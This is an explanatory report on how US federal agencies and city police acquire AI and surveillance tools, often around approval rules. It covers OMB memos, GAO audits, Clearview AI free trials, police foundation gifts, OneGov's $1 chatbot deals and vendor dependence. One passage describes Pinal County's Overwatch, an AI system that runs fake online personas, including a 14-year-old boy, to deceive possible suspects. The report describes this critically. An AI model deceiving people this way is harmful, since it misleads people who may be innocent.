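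The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither answered the reporters nor posted an updated inventory. They may have put the safeguards in place, but the public could not tell. The lack of disclosure matters most at Homeland Security, whose officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries added that they had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

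The only waiver FedScoop describes came from the Energy Department. The chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, and tools classified that way do not need a waiver.

The small number of waivers may be good news, but an agency that can't meet a requirement can also call the project a pilot, decide that the output isn't a "principal basis" for anything, or miss the deadline. Of these options, only a waiver requires a written justification and a report to OMB, so agencies in difficulty probably wouldn't choose it first. More waivers could even be a sign that agencies were taking the rules more seriously.

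### What government auditors found

The survey is about the use of AI. The best evidence on purchasing comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI acquisitions: four each at the Defense Department and Homeland Security, three at the VA and two at GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements, some outside the usual purchasing regulations, and interviewed the officials involved.

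The auditors chose the 13 contracts for variety, so the results can't be generalized to all federal purchases. The contracts also date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 existed, so the review shows which problems the memo has to solve but not whether agencies obey it.

Officials working on a VA system for assessing benefits claims said a lack of technical experts had made it hard to write good criteria for choosing a vendor. M-25-22 directs agencies to assemble a team with the right skills, but that doesn't solve the problem at an agency that hasn't hired data scientists.

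The Defense Department funded Maven, a system that finds potential targets in satellite and aerial images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries that the contracts did not clearly require. They have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

To meet its deadlines, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a system that helps draft local disaster plans, but the contract's terms did not allow it to require testing after the award. M-25-22 would now call for a right to test. But officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed complained that ordinary purchasing is too slow for AI, and senior VA leaders said that a contract can take two years to award. As long as purchasing is this slow, agencies will be tempted to use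 existing contracts.

Agencies sometimes decided against AI tools after asking whether they were worth the money. The Army rejected proposals for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The VA dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Agencies can reject a bad system on these grounds without any special AI rule, but a cost check won't exclude a cheap system that treats people unfairly, and it excludes little when the price is close to zero.

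GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. The VA recorded no lessons from the abandoned suicide-prevention tool, although it had several other AI purchases with the same aim. FEMA staff noticed that a model for judging disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about the problem but kept no record of it. FEMA then renewed the contract for a year, leaving colleagues elsewhere in the country to discover the problem themselves. By February 2026, FEMA had retired the system.

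Officials explained that their departments' policies did not require them to collect lessons. OMB had told GSA to set up a shared online collection of advice on buying AI, but M-25-22 says only that agencies "should" contribute. GAO checked the policies in force in September 2025, three months before agencies had to update them. All four agencies accepted the recommendation to make collecting lessons compulsory, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

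This administrative failing weakens every review before a purchase, because a reviewer can learn most from another agency that has already used the product. Officials at all five agencies said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own.

### Nobody outside has to agree

OMB writes the federal rules, but each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, reviews its own assessments and accepts its own risks. The agency's chief AI officer approves pilots and waivers. OMB receives reports on waivers and can ask for other records, but agencies do not need approval from OMB, Congress or any independent body to buy or launch AI. M-25-21 also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a grocer suing the Agriculture Department would need some legal ground other than a breach of the memo. San Francisco residents, by contrast, can sue over a breach of the city's surveillance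 ordinance.

The chief AI officer's duties can conflict. OMB wants the officer to "champion their agency's AI goals" and promote adoption, but also to oversee compliance and decide when a safeguard can be dropped. A conscientious officer could do both jobs. But if a popular system failed its independent review shortly before launch, the officer would have to weigh a visible success against a risk that might never materialise.

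The usual defence of this arrangement is that outsiders could not keep up. The VA alone has 90 deployed high-impact uses, and San Diego's council struggled with far less demanding technologies, such as newsletter software. People inside an agency also know its work, and OMB can change practice across the executive branch with one document. These are good arguments against a congressional vote on every system, but weaker ones against an outside check on a few decisions, such as waivers of the independent review, which seem to be rare so far.

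Rules that the executive branch makes for itself are also easy to remove. Congress required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, but left most of the content to OMB. OMB's 2024 memo on AI use lasted about a year. Its replacement kept most of the safeguards, which suggests that they have support in both parties, but a future OMB director could drop them without anyone's approval.

Outsiders get involved after the purchase. GAO can recommend changes, and the four agencies accepted its advice this time. Inspectors general can expose violations, as one did with Homeland Security's purchases of phone location data, though ICE refused to stop using the data when told to. If Congress knows about a programme, it can refuse to fund it.

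San Francisco has an outside approver, and its departments still built up a backlog of older tools without approved policies, so the lack of one does not by itself explain the missed federal deadlines. The clearer difference is who checks compliance. San Francisco's Controller audits it, which gave the city an official count of the missing policies. The public count for the federal deadline came from reporters who contacted 28 agencies and compared the answers with what had been posted online.

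## How do grants, gifts and free trials avoid approval?

Ordinary purchasing rules apply when an agency spends its own money, signs a contract or takes ownership of something. Police can often avoid those rules if a donor or another government pays for a technology, if the vendor offers a free trial, or if another organisation owns the system and lets officers use it. Much of this is legal. Surveillance ordinances cover most of these routes on paper, but only about 20 American cities have one, and some of those ordinances deliberately exempt a route.

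### Clearview AI's free trials

A free trial can leave a purchasing office with nothing to review, because there is no bill to pay and no contract to sign. The best-documented example is Clearview AI, which copied more than 3 billion photos from social media and other websites, without permission, so that police could search them for a face. According to leaked data that BuzzFeed News reported on in April 2021, people at 1,803 public agencies ran almost 340,000 Clearview searches between 2018 and February 2020. Most of the heaviest users were police forces, but the data also included 31 public colleges and universities.

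Clearview aimed its offer at individual officers. Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days, and the company encouraged officers to test the software on friends and family. In one email, it promised police in Lakeland, Florida, that installation took a minute, with "No strings attached". Until March 2020, an officer could sign up without a supervisor's permission. Companies such as Slack and Dropbox have sold office software in a similar way, hoping that employees who like the free version will press their employer to pay for the full one.

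The figure of 1,803 counts agencies where somebody used or tested Clearview, with or without permission. When BuzzFeed News contacted them all, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or worked with the software, 210 denied it, and 1,159 did not answer. Officials at 34 agencies had found employees using it without approval. Representatives of 69 agencies first denied any use, then checked and found that there had been some.

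The 34 agencies are about a tenth of the 337 that confirmed use. The true number with unapproved use is probably higher, because an agency was counted only if it investigated and admitted what it found. But not all 1,803 were cases of evasion, since some chiefs knew about the trials, and some searches were only demonstrations at trade shows or officers looking up a colleague. The data came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it, so the 337 confirmations are important evidence that the data was broadly genuine.

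The 69 mistaken denials are perhaps more troubling, because those agencies had been asked directly. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers could not sign up for such a tool on their own. A more thorough search found that a few had signed up in 2019 and used it to investigate threats against schools. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," the captain said. Police in Tacoma, Washington, also denied using Clearview before they found that one officer had run nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial.

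Alameda, California, is a clearer case of officers defying elected officials. The city council voted to ban facial recognition in December 2019, but police kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without city officials knowing. Months before the vote, an officer had warned one of Clearview's founders that getting approval for a paid contract, which the free version did not need, would be "an uphill battle". In Los Angeles, more than 25 officers and investigators ran nearly 475 searches that a deputy chief called "not authorized". The searches broke the department's rules, though not necessarily any law.

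Use of Clearview sometimes led to a purchase. ICE had run more than 8,000 searches by early 2020 and signed a $224,000 contract that August. BuzzFeed News does not say whether ICE's early searches were free, so a giveaway may not have led to the sale. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, were paying only $4,000 for a year's access, and a contract that small could go unnoticed in many cities even without a free trial.

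### Testing before buying

The best argument for free trials is that they help an agency decide whether to buy. Without one, an agency may have to sign a contract before trying the product, as did some of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied. Clearview claimed in its marketing that its product was "100%" accurate across all demographic groups, and a small police department would have had little else to judge it by without a trial.

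Several departments tried Clearview and turned it down. In Leawood, Kansas, two officers ran 50 searches before the department decided not to buy. Police in Texarkana, Texas, stopped after a few months over worries about reliability and privacy. The sheriff of Montgomery County, Ohio, did not mind that two detectives had tested the tool, but still declined to adopt it. These trials worked as defenders of free trials say they should, at almost no cost to taxpayers.

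But a trial only informs a purchase if someone plans it and looks at the results. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, tested Clearview by searching for people he already knew, so he could tell whether the results were right, and wrong results would put no suspect at risk. He got no matches. The Tacoma officer used Clearview in real investigations, and afterwards the department could report only that he knew of no arrests. In Chula Vista, the people who would have decided on a purchase did not know about the trial.

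BuzzFeed News ran a small test by having a source search Clearview for a set of faces, including several generated by a computer. Any match to a generated face had to be false. Clearview returned photos of real people for two of them, a woman and a girl of colour, and made no false matches for the generated white faces. The test was far too small to measure racial bias, but it was designed to catch errors that a year of searching for unknown suspects might never reveal.

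After March 2020, Clearview began requiring officers to get a superior's approval for a trial and each agency to appoint an administrator to monitor use. This should stop an officer from signing up in secret, but a supervisor can approve the trial without telling the council, and the company can drop the requirement at any time.

Licence plate readers and drones are harder to try in secret, since someone may notice a new camera on a pole, but the equipment is difficult to remove after the trial. Nott's *The “Free Trial” Police State* describes how vendors such as Flock Safety and Axon offer police free trials, often without the hearings and votes that a paid contract would need. The article is openly hostile to police surveillance, and its evidence is uneven. For example, Nott argues that trials escape proper security checks and cites dozens of Flock cameras streaming live footage to anyone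 with a browser, but does not say whether those cameras were on trial.

Denver is a better example of how hard it is to withdraw a working system. In May 2025 its council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's contract for Flock's plate readers, but the mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them. According to Nott, the city had no valid contract for them during that time. A February 2026 news headline listed by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, reported that Denver was dropping Flock and had picked another plate-reader vendor. The council's vote may have contributed to Denver's decision to drop Flock, but it did not end the city's use of plate readers.

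Denver's police have also been trying out competing vendors' drones, which fly to emergency calls ahead of officers. Comparing the drones is a sensible way to choose between them, but it leaves out the question of whether the police should have such drones at all, which residents might want to debate. San Francisco's voters have gone further and given their police a legal right to a one-year pilot.

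### Gifts from police foundations

A gift avoids rules that apply only when a city spends its own money. Many gifts come through police foundations, which are private charities that raise money for police departments. In 2007 the Los Angeles Police Foundation gave the city's police software that the company Palantir had originally built for spy agencies. The software let officers track people by combining crime reports with data from sources such as cameras and license plate readers.

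The Los Angeles department could easily have afforded the software. But ProPublica reported in 2014 that an ordinary purchase would have taken about a year and required public meetings, the city council's approval and possibly competitive bidding. A gift avoided all of that because the city's rule applied to purchases. Nonprofit Quarterly also describes the gift as a way to bypass the council, though neither publication alleges that it was illegal.

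Police foundations can also keep their donors secret. As charities, they need not report who gave money or how much, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. Report Shows Police Foundations Undermine Rule Of Law* (2022). The group wants to abolish the foundations, but this secrecy should worry their supporters too, because a council that does not know who paid for a camera cannot check whether the money came from its manufacturer. The secrecy has limits, however. The EFF notes that a judge ordered the Atlanta Police Foundation to release records about a police training centre it was building.

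In June 2025 San Francisco was considering an ordinance to accept $9,381,571 from a police nonprofit and Ripple, the cryptocurrency company of the billionaire Chris Larsen, according to Mission Local (2025). The gift was for the police department's real-time investigation centre, which Nott says moved from public premises into offices sublet from Ripple. Larsen had also been one of the main funders of Proposition E, the ballot measure that loosened the city's approval rule for the police.

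Elected officials had to approve this gift by passing an ordinance. But the ordinance would also let the police accept and spend future donations from the nonprofit, and it would waive competitive bidding for whatever they bought with them. A supervisor who supported the $9.4 million gift would therefore also be approving gifts not yet offered. The police would still have to submit a use policy for any new surveillance technology, though Proposition E would let them use the technology before submitting one.

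Some cities require a council vote only for large gifts. In Fresno, California, the shopping-centre company Macerich gave the police chief's foundation $33,500 for five Flock plate readers in areas with organised retail theft. The city had to put the gift to its council because it was worth more than $25,000. Each reader cost $3,350 a year, so three readers for two years would have cost $20,100 and needed no vote under that rule. A company could also stay under the limit by giving five readers for one year and repeating the gift the next year. A price limit is therefore a poor measure of how much surveillance a city is getting, though there is no sign that anyone in Fresno structured a gift to avoid a vote.

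Los Angeles now sends at least some donated technology to its council, which gives residents an opportunity to object. They had no such opportunity with Palantir in 2007. In 2025 the council was considering license plate readers that the police foundation wanted to donate for West Los Angeles. The Los Feliz Neighborhood Council's *Community Impact Statement* (2025) opposed the gift, arguing that wealthy donors had too much influence over the police and that the department had shared plate data with immigration agencies.

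### Grants that arrive before the details

Grants also spare a city from spending its own money, though the council often does vote on whether to accept them. But it may accept money for a broad purpose before anyone tells it what the police will buy. Seattle's police acquired their drone this way, and not necessarily unlawfully, since the council had authorised them to take the money that paid for it.

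Nott points to the federal Homeland Security Grant Program, which reimburses cities for counterterrorism equipment that police then use in everyday work. The city may have to pay the software fees once the grant runs out. By then officers will have used the system for a year or more, and a council member who wants to stop paying will have to explain why the city should switch it off.

A government that awards a grant examines the application, but it has its own aims. In Arizona, the legislature put $10 million into a fund against human trafficking, with $2 million for a state police intelligence centre and $8 million for local police. The Arizona Department of Public Safety's *FY2024 Human Trafficking Program DPS* (2024) limits each local agency to $500,000 and describes a review panel that helps to assess applications. Such a panel can judge whether a project is likely to reduce trafficking,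 but its role is not to judge whether a county's residents would accept the methods. One sheriff's office used its grant for an unusual method.

### What Pinal County was told about Overwatch

Pinal County, south-east of Phoenix, bought Overwatch from the company Massive Blue. Overwatch creates fake online personas, run by AI, that talk to suspects and gather evidence. They include a shy 14-year-old boy, a pimp and a "college protestor". According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, Overwatch scans social media and other internet channels for possible suspects, then approaches them under a persona. If that description is right, Overwatch is an AI agent, and an unusually risky one, because it is designed to deceive people who may be innocent.

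Liberty Nation, drawing on reporting by 404 Media and Wired, reports that the contract was worth $360,000 and covered up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation, with round-the-clock monitoring of social media. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant meant for preventing human trafficking. Criminal Legal News puts the cost at "nearly half a million dollars" but does not explain the figure. The $360,000 figure is more credible because it comes with the terms of the contract.

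The county's elected supervisors had several chances to examine the deal. The meeting index of Pinal County (2024) lists a Massive Blue contract for 19 June, held over from 5 June. On 7 August an agreement with the company appeared among the consent items, which a board normally approves together without discussing each one. In that item, Pinal County described Overwatch as "innovative intelligence reporting powered by AI and machine learning technology" that would deliver "various crime leads". The description did not mention fake people or that one of them posed as a child. The preceding item, about a television company filming the sheriff's deputies, was more than twice as long and specified that the crew could film patrol cars, jails and badges.

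One supervisor, Kevin Cavanaugh, asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the programme. The chief deputy declined to go into detail, saying it was "essentially trade secrets" and he did not want to "tip our hand to the bad guys". As of summer 2024, Overwatch had not led to any arrests. The journalist Jason Koebler later asked the county for presentations and training materials about the product, but the page for his request, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, is marked "Rejected".

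The supervisors approved Overwatch, but with so little information that their approval meant very little. Police have good reasons to keep undercover work secret, and publishing the names of the personas would have made them useless. But the sheriff's office could have explained, without identifying any of the personas, that it wanted AI characters to pose as children and protesters. The supervisors' 7 August agenda also included a private session for legal advice on another matter. If state law allowed it, they could have heard the details of Overwatch in private too.

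It is less clear whether the grant came first. In November 2023, about six months before the Massive Blue contract came to the supervisors, the Arizona Department of Emergency and Military Affairs (2023) listed three anti-trafficking awards in Pinal County, worth $1,006,370 in total. The list does not name the products the awards would pay for. Still, the grant probably made the purchase easier to approve, because voting no would not have saved the county any money.

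A surveillance ordinance might not have helped in Pinal County, where the buyer was the sheriff. San Francisco's ordinance, for example, lets the sheriff claim an exemption for technology used in investigations.

### Using somebody else's system

Police can also use technology that their city does not own and may never have discussed. Cambridge police need the council's approval for their own surveillance tools, but under an unsigned copy of the City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Use Policy*, they can obtain surveillance data from outside organisations, or share it with them, without the council's prior approval. If a shopping centre installs cameras and offers the footage to the police, they can take it without asking the council, although they might have needed a vote to install the same cameras themselves.

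This permission makes sense when a shop has filmed a robbery, because the police should be able to get the recording that afternoon without waiting for a council meeting. But it also appears to cover a permanent feed from hundreds of private cameras. Cambridge's annual report form might not reveal such a feed, because departments are told to list the organisations with which they shared data, and a department might reasonably take this to mean only the data it gave away.

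San Diego's 2022 ordinance exempts local officers who serve on federal task forces, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), an advocacy group that opposes the exemption. An officer on such a task force could lawfully use another agency's tool even if the council has never reviewed it. By contrast, the San Francisco officers who allegedly asked Daly City's police to run facial recognition searches are accused of breaking the law, because their own city bans them from using the technology.

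Nott reports that court filings from February 2026 allege that federal agencies ran more than 1.6 million searches of Californian cities' license plate data through "side-door" features in the software, without city officials knowing. If this is true, the agencies benefited from a large camera network without buying it, and the cities' approvals did not protect the data.

A private organisation can also own the equipment from the start. In late 2025 Nashville's mayor asked the city council to approve an agreement that would send $15 million in state surveillance money to a local nonprofit, Truthout reported. The council could vote on the agreement, but if the nonprofit then bought the cameras, later purchases might not count as the city's. Lacy's *Dispatch from the December 15th Budget and Finance Committee Meeting* compares the plan to New Orleans, where an NPR investigation found that police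 had gained access to live facial recognition through a private nonprofit. In both cities, oversight depends mainly on whether an approval rule covers equipment the police use or only equipment they own.

### Which rules close which route

Palo Alto, California, has one of the more complete rules. Its municipal code section *Council approval required for contracts, agreements, grant applications and donations* covers gifts of any value and contracts "of any type and any amount". Berkeley's municipal code also requires approval before the city expands a vendor's permission to use or share surveillance data, which could matter for systems like Flock's. The table shows how these and other rules apply to each route.

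| Route | Trigger it can miss | A rule that covers it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | Signing a contract | The ACLU's model bill and San Francisco's law cover free technology; Utah barred state agencies from accepting free trials | An officer who signs up without telling anyone |
| Gift | Spending city money | Palo Alto's council must approve any donated surveillance technology | In Fresno, a gift of $25,000 or less |
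| Grant | Spending city money | Palo Alto's council must approve the application as well as the money | An application that does not name the product |
| Borrowed access | Owning the system | Palo Alto and Berkeley require approval for agreements to use an outsider's technology or data | A favour between officers, with no agreement |

Palo Alto's rule is least clear about free trials. An officer who clicks "I agree" on a website may be entering into a contract or accepting a donation, but a police department could argue that a 30-day test is neither. San Francisco's law and the ACLU's model bill leave less room for that argument because they explicitly cover borrowed and free technology. Utah's legislature banned free trials for state agencies in 2021, including careful trials that lead an agency to reject a bad product.

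Even a clear rule needs some way to catch people who ignore it, as Alameda's council discovered. A technical barrier may prevent more violations than another clause would. When BuzzFeed News told the California attorney general's office that its employees appeared to have Clearview accounts, the state's justice department blocked Clearview's website on their work devices. The block would stop an employee who had never read the rules, but not one who used a personal phone.

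## How does new AI capability arrive under contracts already in place?

Federal agencies often gain AI without making a new decision to buy it. A vendor adds a feature to software the agency already has, staff place an order on a contract that another agency negotiated, or an employee uses a chatbot that nobody approved. Since August 2025, agencies have been able to get the leading chatbots for $1 or less, so budget officers have little spending to question. Federal AI rules still apply to much of this on paper, but agencies can follow them only if someone notices that there is a decision to make.

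### Features nobody ordered

GSA itself has acquired AI this way. It bought software to track maintenance of its buildings and equipment, and the software came with a customer-support chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra.

An agency that accepts an extra like this skips the stage of working out what it needs. It has no requirements to test the chatbot against, and the contract may not mention AI. GAO acknowledges that agencies can get upgrades faster when vendors take the lead, but warns of unexpected costs and "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. GAO reports no trouble with this chatbot, and a maintenance help desk is a fairly safe place for one. But if GSA bought the same software today, the budget office's purchasing memo, M-25-22, might not cover it because of the exemption for common commercial products.

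Well-documented cases of an agency's software gaining agent functions through an update alone are hard to find, but two recent offers come close. GSA's OneGov deal with ServiceNow discounts agentic features alongside the company's AI platform, so an existing customer could add agents to a system its staff already know, though it would probably have to place an order. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced a preview of an agentic Gemini product for government services. If Google later adds these agents to its standard government suite, agencies that already have Gemini could receive them without ordering anything.

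Such updates may not be rare, even though few cases are known. M-25-22 only advises agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features, so an update may leave no public record. A researcher could compare vendors' release notes with agencies' yearly AI inventories and ask about any agent feature that appears only in the notes.

Agencies can also receive new models under orders they have already placed. Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI's current OneGov deal covers ChatGPT models until the end of 2028. An agency that signed up in October 2026 will probably use models that did not exist at the time. The deal also offers some access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, which is a very different product from a chatbot.

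### Ordering from an existing contract

Agencies can order from GSA's catalogue of vendors, the Multiple Award Schedule, at prices GSA has already negotiated. They also sign their own contracts that fix the terms but leave quantities and dates open. In both cases, staff can place an order without most of the work of a new contract.

FEMA got its disaster-planning tool through the Schedule to meet its deadlines, and so lost the chance to require testing after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026. GAO doesn't say why, so the retirement may have had nothing to do with the lack of testing.

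Many of M-25-22's safeguards depend on negotiating contract terms, and an agency has less room to negotiate when it orders a product under an existing contract. It can still refuse the product, but it may not be able to change the terms.

Orders like FEMA's are becoming more common. Recent changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, generally require agencies to use the Schedule and other government-wide contracts in certain circumstances. In July 2025 the budget office also told agencies to consolidate their purchasing through GSA. This could improve the terms, because if GSA writes a right to test into the main contract, every agency that orders from it gets that right, including agencies with no AI experts. But if GSA leaves out a protection, the omission affects all of those agencies too.

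Agencies can sometimes test products and still move fast. Officials working on Maven, the military system that finds potential targets in images, reported giving several vendors fairly small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger purchases. This approach takes more staff time than placing a single order, and FEMA might not have managed it before its deadlines.

### What agencies got for a dollar

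GSA started OneGov in April 2025. That August it offered agencies a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1, then a year of Gemini for $0.47, as Bell recounts in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*. It made similar deals for Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Perplexity, at prices from nothing to $1. The deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

| Product | First price | End of the first offer | What followed |
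|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | Half-price usage and no access fee until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 31 October 2026, after a one-month extension | 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | 15 November 2026, after a first extension | A second extension, to 28 February 2027 |

Reports differ on Claude's original price. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives it as $1 per user. At that price, an agency with 50,000 staff would pay $50,000 instead of $1, which is still very little for a year's access.

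In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, a GSA official said that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. That is an average of roughly 28,000 people per order, though some people may have received several products. The 3.4 million figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they used the products. OpenAI counted just over 1 million users, including people in state and local government.

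GSA defends OneGov on grounds of both money and speed. It puts the savings at nearly $1.7 billion, of which $1.4 billion comes from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA purchasing official, argued that agencies that buy separately lose bargaining power, duplicate purchases and get different terms. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told Nextgov/FCW that the deals let agencies with little AI experience experiment on low-risk uses.

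The savings figure comes to about $400 per employee, but agencies save that much only if they would otherwise have spent it, and many of those 3.5 million people would probably have had no AI subscription. The argument about bargaining power is stronger, since a single buyer for the whole government can ask for things that a small agency can't. Whitman's argument fits a small trial, but some departments gave the tools to their entire workforce.

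A nominal price mainly weakens review by budget officials, because almost any product seems worth $1. Competitors can still object, as the AI company Ask Sage did when it filed a protest with GAO in August 2025, within days of the first deals. But a protest is about whether the government treated rival sellers fairly, and it would not normally settle whether 28,000 people should have the tool.

### Does a low price create dependence?

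Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who welcomed the changes to GSA's AI clause, thinks the $1 deals will cost the government later. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026. The Federal Acquisition Regulation already contains a warning about vendors that sell below cost at first and expect to recover the money afterwards. In her account, the low price makes the purchase seem safe, so the agency adopts the tool quickly without settling what happens next. Staff then build projects and habits around it. By the time the offer ends, the vendor knows that moving to another product would disrupt months of work.

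Tillipman argues that people won't want to leave the products, though she doesn't claim that leaving is technically hard. She said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account. She wants agencies to secure later prices and exit rights before adoption, when a vendor still has something to gain by agreeing.

A later case at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tests Tillipman's argument. HHS gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, a couple of months after ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. In October 2026, as the $1 offer was about to end, the department announced that it planned to award Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. It said only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI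 competition* (2026), Tillipman called this an apparent admission of dependence and questioned the justification, since these are fairly general chatbot services.

The department's claim is also hard to accept because at least part of the department had found an alternative to Claude. HHS had switched Claude off earlier that year, after President Trump's dispute with Anthropic, and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began moving its chatbot from Claude to Gemini. GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, after a court blocked the ban, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

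Switching was disruptive. One FDA employee said the ban would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. But that work would have begun in 2024, before OneGov existed, so the quote is good evidence that agencies come to depend on AI tools but weaker evidence that the $1 price causes this. A researcher could test the effect of the price by comparing how often agencies changed vendors after $1 deals and after normally priced ones.

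The renewals went better than Tillipman's argument might suggest. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company dropped a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month and halved its usage prices. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can leave without breaking a spending commitment. But the vendors set the list prices on which these discounts are based, and an agency's total bill now depends on how much its staff use the tools.

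The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal employment policy, tries to avoid depending on one vendor by giving its staff ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wants people to move to the best tool so that vendors "compete for our business every day". More than 70% of OPM's staff use at least one of the four. Having alternatives should help OPM negotiate, but HHS also had a second chatbot and still said that only Claude would meet its needs. OPM must also keep track of changes to four products instead of one.

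Usage-based prices create a different problem for budget officials. Agencies pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The analyst firm Gartner says that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens, so costs are hard to predict, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). A few heavy users can account for much of the bill. An agent that works through 200 permit files will probably use far more tokens than a clerk who asks for one letter, so spending could rise sharply with no new purchase.

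Usage-based pricing might be useful for oversight. Under a flat price, the bill stays the same even if staff change how they use a product. When the price depends on usage, managers could see from a sudden rise in the bill that somebody may have started running agents. But they would have to check the bill for such changes, and it would not show what the agents were doing.

OpenAI has extended its offer to state, local and tribal governments, and says the offer could reach about 23 million people. A city department could therefore start with no licence fee and a few dollars of usage. City IT staff told Johnson and colleagues that they struggled to notice small purchases like this. Such a purchase also resembles the free trials through which police departments began using Clearview.

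GSA also gave agencies a free platform, USAi, for trying several companies' models. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that fifteen agencies were piloting it and that GSA planned to start charging in the 2027 fiscal year. A platform with several models at least lets an agency compare products before it depends on one.

### Agreements outside the purchasing regulation

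Some agencies may use other transaction agreements, which generally fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Defense Department can use them for research and prototypes and, under certain conditions, for the production that follows. In July 2025 it signed one with each of four leading AI companies to speed up its adoption of advanced AI. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which the department was not committed to spend.

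The Air Force used another unusual arrangement, a partnership intermediary agreement, for a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Under this agreement, the Wright Brothers Institute helped the Air Force assess the technology and get expert advice.

These agreements can attract companies that don't usually sell to the government, because the two sides can negotiate over intellectual property and avoid the government's special accounting requirements. This argument for them was probably stronger before OneGov, when it was less clear how much the leading AI companies wanted federal customers. GAO has found that the agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. GAO contrasts this with the budget office's advice that agencies may need more transparency for high-impact AI.

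An agency that uses one of these agreements therefore loses some of the standard terms and records that help auditors see what it bought. It can write equivalent terms into the agreement, but it has to think of them and persuade the company to accept them. The move from prototype to production is risky because officials may have accepted loose terms for an experiment, and they need to revisit those terms before the system does real work.

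The Defense Department has kept adding suppliers, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. M-25-22's exemption for national security systems would probably apply to much of this work, whatever kind of agreement the department used.

Buying AI through ordinary commercial channels would not necessarily solve the problem. Tillipman (2026), writing about military AI contracts, argues that the government has failed to secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards in commercial purchases. OpenAI's contract allows "any lawful use", but the company keeps control of the cloud system and its safety features. Tillipman thinks this control could restrict the military more than the written limits Anthropic wanted. An official who read only the contract could misjudge what the system will do.

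### Staff who bring their own tools

Employees can also use AI that their agency never acquired. Thomson Reuters reports that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved, compared with 34% of professionals across all the industries it surveyed. A purchasing review can't catch this use because the agency doesn't buy anything.

The 27% figure is only a rough guide to American agencies. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) draws on a March and April 2026 survey of 1,816 people in 62 countries and concentrates on legal, tax and finance work. Government staff were only part of the sample. If there were 200 of them, for example, chance could move the result by about six percentage points in either direction. Some people may also have been reluctant to admit breaking a rule. The question covers both an employee who once asked a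 chatbot to fix a sentence and one who pastes in case files every day.

An unapproved agent could do more damage than an unapproved chatbot. If a clerk connects a personal agent to a work email account, the agent may be able to read and send whatever the clerk can. The agency's records might show only that the clerk sent the messages.

Probably the best argument for cheap, approved tools is that a clerk who already has a good chatbot at work has less reason to use a private one, and the agency can set limits on the approved version. Private accounts also make it harder to take a tool away. When HHS switched off Claude in 2026, some staff may have moved to personal accounts. The department could find out by checking whether visits to Claude's public website rose on its network after the ban.

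## Would the existing rules cover an AI agent?

An agent that can stop somebody's benefits would fall under Canada's directive and the US federal rules on using AI, but probably not under San Francisco's surveillance ordinance. Small changes to the agent, or to how an office gets it, can change which of these rules apply.

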